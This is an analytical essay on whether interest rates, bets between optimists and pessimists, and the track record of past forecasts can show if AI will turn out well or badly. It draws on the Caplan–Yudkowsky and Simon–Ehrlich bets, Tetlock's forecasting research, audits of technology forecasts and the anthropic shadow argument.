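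Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tried to explain why the natural rate, the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each major AI release. If AI had caused the rise, the total should have been positive, but it was between −0.23 and −0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and central bank meetings explained none of it. Investors may have absorbed AI news gradually, on days outside these windows. The data also stop at the end of 2025, before much of the latest rise.

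### Would a better-informed investor correct the price?

It is hard to profit from correcting the market with 30-year bonds, although defenders of the interest-rate test argue that someone would get rich by doing so if markets were badly wrong about AI. An investor who is sure that the real rate should be 5% instead of 3.2% could borrow a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end, sell it, and buy it back about 40% cheaper once the rate reaches 5%. But if the rate first falls to 2.2%, the bond's price rises by a third, and the investor may run out of money before the rate rises.

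An investor who expects AI to cause human extinction can profit from that forecast only if other people become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If nobody else believes the forecast until the end, the investor earns nothing from it, even if it is correct.

Many bond buyers also have no special insight into AI. Pension funds buy long bonds to match the pensions they owe, and central banks buy them to manage the economy. Halperin replies that markets are generally good at predicting the future. That is a fair point about next year's inflation, because traders get regular feedback on it, but they have had no such feedback on a technology that could end the world or make everyone rich. Bond prices also reflect traders' outlooks, weighted by how much money each trader has.

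### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can avoid some of these problems by betting directly with each other. An ordinary bet on the end of the world doesn't work, because a pessimist who wins can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, got around this in January 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately (Caplan, 2017). If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

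These look like even odds, since Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't. But he gets his money 13 years before he may have to pay. If he could otherwise borrow or invest at a real rate *i*, the bet is worth taking when the probability of doom *p* satisfies

100 > 200 × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *i*)¹³.

| Real interest rate *i* | Probability of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even |
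|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The bet is in effect a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, which the borrower does not have to repay if the world ends. Someone with high-interest credit card debt should accept it even if they think AI is harmless.

Caplan's side has a similar problem. If he could earn 2% safely elsewhere, the loan is worth making as long as the chance of not being repaid is below 35%, whether because the world ends or because Yudkowsky goes bankrupt or refuses to pay. Caplan could ask him to set the $200 aside as a guarantee, but then Yudkowsky would have less to spend before the end than if he had not bet. Money before the end is valuable only to someone who wants to spend it and knows roughly when to do so.

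A bet also shows only which side of the break-even point each person is on. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan's second bet, with Greg Colbourn, in which Caplan paid $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. The other bettor put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but someone who put it at 1% might have accepted the same terms. Colbourn's opponent also wanted to raise money for animal charities, a reason to bet that is unrelated to AI.

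### Bets on how much will change

Bets on economic growth are easier to settle, because both sides should still be alive when the result is known. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes a rebound from a recession.

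At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. They may need a somewhat higher chance for the bet to be worthwhile, since they would win in a world where they were probably already richer and needed the money less. The same reasoning links growth to interest rates.

In Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if something dramatic enough happens in either direction by the end of 2044, so his winning wouldn't show that AI had been good for people. To bet on whether AI does more good than harm, two people would need a measure they both accept, as Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich had when they bet on metal prices.

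## The historical record of technological optimism and pessimism

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich is probably the best-known contest between an optimist and a pessimist about the future. Ehrlich, a biologist, forecast in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, which didn't happen. Simon, an economist, thought human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. He offered to bet that any raw materials Ehrlich chose would become cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

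On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each of five metals. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58% of their real value.

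Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the bet between Ehrlich and Simon in other years. Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, with an average return of 12.8% over all 99. The period he and Simon actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. With 25-year bets, he would have won 59.5% of the time.

This doesn't vindicate Ehrlich. The periods overlap, so one jump in prices affects many of them, and 109 years contain only about ten separate decades. The data also end in 2008, after several years of steep price rises. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, and would also have won a single bet on the whole century.

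How much Simon's win should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely each view made it. Suppose people who expect growing abundance give him a 70% chance of winning any ten-year bet, and people who expect growing scarcity give him 38%, about the rate that Kiel and colleagues found. His win is then about 1.8 times as likely under the first view as under the second, so a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should move to 65% for abundance. Simon would have needed to win in five consecutive decades for the evidence to favour his view by 20 to 1.

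Simon and Ehrlich had once agreed on a measure to bet on, but they never agreed on a rematch. *Truth Serum* describes a list of new bets that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1995, including bets that temperatures and carbon dioxide would rise. Simon refused them all because he thought they weren't really about human well-being. An optimist can expect carbon dioxide to rise and still expect people to live better.

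### Boomsters and doomsters

Testing whether optimists or pessimists forecast better requires many forecasts from many people. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports on about 20 years of collecting such forecasts. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, 284 experts in fields such as politics and economics made 82,361 predictions. Many questions had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying the same.

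Tetlock also used the experts' answers to questions about their general beliefs to place them on three scales. One ran from left to right in politics, another from idealism to realism, and the third from "doomster" to "boomster". Doomsters thought the world was running out of resources, while boomsters thought people would find affordable substitutes for whatever ran short. The third scale therefore measures people's worldview more than how cheerful or anxious they are.

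*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book, reports that experts' positions on this scale predicted their accuracy, but only weakly. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that moderates forecast better than extreme optimists, who overestimated the chance of change for the better, or extreme pessimists, who overestimated the chance of change for the worse.

How experts thought predicted their accuracy better than any of these beliefs did. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and readily criticised their own. On a scale where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better, foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. Even the foxes did worse than a cautious rule for extending past trends (0.035) and much worse than statistical models (0.07).

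Among hedgehogs, people with extreme views did far worse than moderates, but holding extreme views made little difference among foxes. Strong optimism or pessimism therefore seems to have hurt mainly the experts who applied it to everything.

Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast they changed their views by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for foxes. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%. A hedgehog who was right half the time could therefore become more and more confident.

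Foxes had a different weakness. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine several futures in detail, foxes in particular came to think each one more likely, until their probabilities added up to well over 100%. There is limited evidence that this made their forecasts worse. Someone who reads a vivid scenario of AI disaster or abundance could likewise overestimate its probability.

Most of these forecasts covered five years or less, and few were about technology. A smaller part of the project consisted of forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

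On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, where lower is better, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. They even beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Both subjects became harder to forecast over longer periods. Tetlock and his co-authors admit that they chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance, and participants spent only about a minute on each country.

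The 1997 group also reported how much they trusted nuclear deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war. Those who trusted it less gave higher probabilities of nuclear war. The correlation between trust and forecast was −0.55 for the next 10 years and −0.77 for the next 100, so trust explained 30% and 59% of the variation in forecasts. The link was stronger for the longer period, for which forecasters had less evidence. Both percentages are far higher than the share of variation in attitudes to AI that personality explains.

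But this belief concerned only one danger. Trust in deterrence had no correlation with forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread, and people who expected them to spread weren't noticeably more likely to expect nuclear war, though a sample of 34 could easily miss a moderate correlation. A general pessimist should have expected both. In FRI's 2022 tournament, by contrast, people who gave higher forecasts for one danger tended to give higher forecasts for others.

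People who trusted deterrence scored better on forecasts of whether there would be a nuclear war by 2022, because there wasn't one. Proliferation specialists also did better, averaging 0.01 against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that one nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed that ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

### Audits of technology forecasts

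Several researchers have collected old forecasts about technology and counted how many came true. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examines 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a list published in 1967. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 ("bingo") to 5 ("what were they thinking?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

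About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were correct. They were right about computers in business and satellite television, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any other field. The economist John Kay similarly notes that someone in 1966 who extended past trends would have expected far more progress than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

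Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their list. If they meant they expected that many to come true, they were far too confident.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a more favourable result. Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s, mostly for 2020. They counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had thoroughly tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally, and they could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

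Kott and Perconti contrast this 76% with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule, because Fye and colleagues also required the forecast date to be roughly right. An invention forecast in 1990 to arrive in 2010, for example, had to arrive between 2004 and 2016.

Science-fiction writers are a useful test of forecasting because people remember them for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of them about events 30 or more years ahead. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky reports that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the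 time.

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Some of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive given how hard his predictions were, but acknowledges that there is no clear standard for a "fine" record. He had a stake in the answer, since he was defending his own long-range claims about AI. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, recalls often smirking at a prediction and then realising that it had come true under another name, which a less patient judge would have missed and marked wrong.

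The software engineer Dan Luu is much harsher about well-known futurists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a technological optimist, has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked a list of predictions that an article had cited for this claim and found that 7% were correct. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. At the time, life expectancy worldwide was rising by about 0.3 years a year.

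| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | Eight judges' average rating is "okay" or better | about 45% |
| 81 military technologies (Kott and Perconti) | Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| The same 81 | At least half true | 81% |
| The same 81 | Research in the area is active and has advanced | 89% |
| Technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
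| Asimov's predictions (Arb) | Judged correct | about 50% |
| Heinlein's predictions (Arb) | Judged correct | about 35% |
| A list of Kurzweil's predictions (Luu) | Judged correct | 7% |

Luu found that people who applied one big idea to everything forecast badly, whether the idea was environmental doom or limitless wealth. More accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. This fits Tetlock's results, although Luu picked the more accurate forecasters from memory, which could have biased the comparison. One of them, Bryan Caplan, scored 100% by betting against other people's wild predictions, but this may show less skill than scoring 50% on bold forecasts, because his were cautious.

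Muehlhauser looked for lessons in records like these and concluded that there were few to find. *How feasible is long range forecasting* gives several of his reasons. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and the information needed to check the precise ones can be hard to find. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Muehlhauser's review of Kahn and Wiener adds that nobody knows what other informed people would have predicted at the time, so we can't tell whether 45% is good.

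Even a precise forecast can be hard to grade. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.15 billion. The forecast was about 3% too high for the total population but about 10% too high for the increase since 1975, and a judge could reasonably grade it on either measure.

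Kott and Perconti also note that they didn't count technologies the forecasters left out, so a list of forecasts could score 76% and still miss the most important invention of the period. Above all, these audits mostly measure whether inventions arrived, not whether they did more good than harm.

### Judging a technology afterwards

A technology's net effect should be easier to judge once the technology has spread. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation funded "retrospective technology assessments", which examined how older technologies had affected society and whether people at the time could have foreseen those effects. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compared early predictions about the telephone with what happened.

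The telephone often had opposite effects at once. It helped companies move their offices away from their factories and into city skyscrapers, but it also helped people move to the suburbs. It let people do business privately from home, where anyone could now interrupt them by calling. A historian who knows all these effects must still decide how much each one matters and guess what would have happened without the telephone, including whether people would have used the telegraph more.

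These problems are worse for nuclear weapons. After more than 80 years, people still dispute whether they have done more good than harm. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and just over 200,000 people. Since then there has been no war on the scale of the Second World War, which killed about 70 million. Defenders of nuclear weapons credit deterrence for this, while critics say the world has been lucky.

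Suppose two historians agree that without nuclear weapons there would have been a 50% chance of another war that killed 70 million people. Preventing it was therefore worth 35 million lives on average. They also agree that a nuclear war would have killed 500 million. One thinks the chance of such a war was 1 in 10,000 each year, and the other thinks it was 1 in 200. Over 80 years, these give

(1 − 0.9999⁸⁰) × 500 million ≈ 4 million expected deaths,

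(1 − 0.995⁸⁰) × 500 million ≈ 165 million expected deaths.

The first historian thinks that, on average, nuclear weapons have saved about 31 million lives, and the second thinks they have caused a net loss of 130 million. They agree about the deaths that actually happened. Counting only those deaths would leave out the second historian's 165 million expected deaths, but it would also mean calling a reckless gamble good because it happened to turn out well.

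Evidence such as military records can help narrow down how close the world came to nuclear war, but people's reading of the past also seems to depend heavily on their worldview. In Tetlock and colleagues' 1997 group, people who trusted deterrence more tended to think the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war fewer times (a correlation of −0.79). The causation could go either way, since studying the near misses gives people a good reason to distrust deterrence.

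People in 2046 could disagree about AI's net effect even with excellent data on the previous 20 years. If AI hasn't caused a catastrophe by then, they may argue about whether the danger was small or they were lucky.

### Disasters that leave no historians

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, as optimists often point out, but that would be true in any history that people are alive to read, however dangerous the past was. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow".

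If a disaster strikes half of 1,000 inhabited planets and kills everyone on nine out of ten of the planets it strikes, people remain on the 500 planets that escaped it and the 50 that survived it. Only 50 of those 550 planets, or 9%, have the disaster in their history, although it struck half of the original 1,000. Survivors who estimate the danger from their own records will therefore tend to put it far too low.

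Critics reply that survival is still evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. The prisoner wouldn't have been alive to observe any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect they missed on purpose. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas also argues that our inability to observe our own extinction doesn't bias estimates based on the historical record.

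The two sides disagree about whether our existence counts as evidence. Suppose one theory puts the chance of extinction at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of surviving 80 years is then 45% under the first and 99% under the second. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the safer theory by a factor of 2.2. If we take our existence for granted, every surviving observer was certain to find 80 years without extinction under either theory, so survival favours neither.

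The critics' position seems more natural for ordinary decisions, because the prisoner would be foolish to learn nothing. But it offers little reassurance about AI. Under the same two theories, the chances of surviving the four years since ChatGPT's release were about 96% and almost 100%, so humanity's survival favours the safer theory by a factor of only about 1.04. Survival so far is also weak evidence about future AI systems that may be much more capable.

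The anthropic shadow hides from the historical record only disasters that tend to leave no survivors. People can still learn from smaller accidents and from how governments and companies responded to them. But to estimate the risk of extinction from this evidence, they need a theory of how a small disaster could grow into a large one.

### Which past cases to count

The rate a forecaster draws from the historical record also depends on which cases they include. Tetlock and colleagues asked whether particular countries would become nuclear powers within 25 years, and the answer turned out to be yes for 5 of the 42 questions, or 12%. They asked only about countries where this seemed at all plausible. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries in both years they posed the questions, the same five events would have given a rate of about 1%.

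AI could belong to several reference classes. One is computer technology, where Albright's judges marked about 80% of forecasts correct. But a forecast that AI will cure most cancers also depends on biology and clinical trials, and at most half of Kahn and Wiener's health forecasts came true. A forecaster might reasonably use the first rate to predict what AI will be able to do and the second to predict how soon patients will benefit.

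Choosing a reference class for AI's net effect is harder. Optimists can list old fears that now look silly, such as the fear that train travel would damage people's health, while pessimists can list asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies kept selling long after doctors had warned about them. Both lists are accurate, but neither gives a fair estimate of how often such fears prove right, because each side chose its cases knowing how they had turned out.

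An optimist and a pessimist could avoid picking only convenient cases by agreeing on a selection rule before looking at the results. For example, they could take every technology that a national academy of science warned about between 1950 and 2000, then have people who don't know their views judge how each one turned out. They would still have to agree that AI is similar enough to those technologies, which they may not do if one of them expects AI to become more capable than people.
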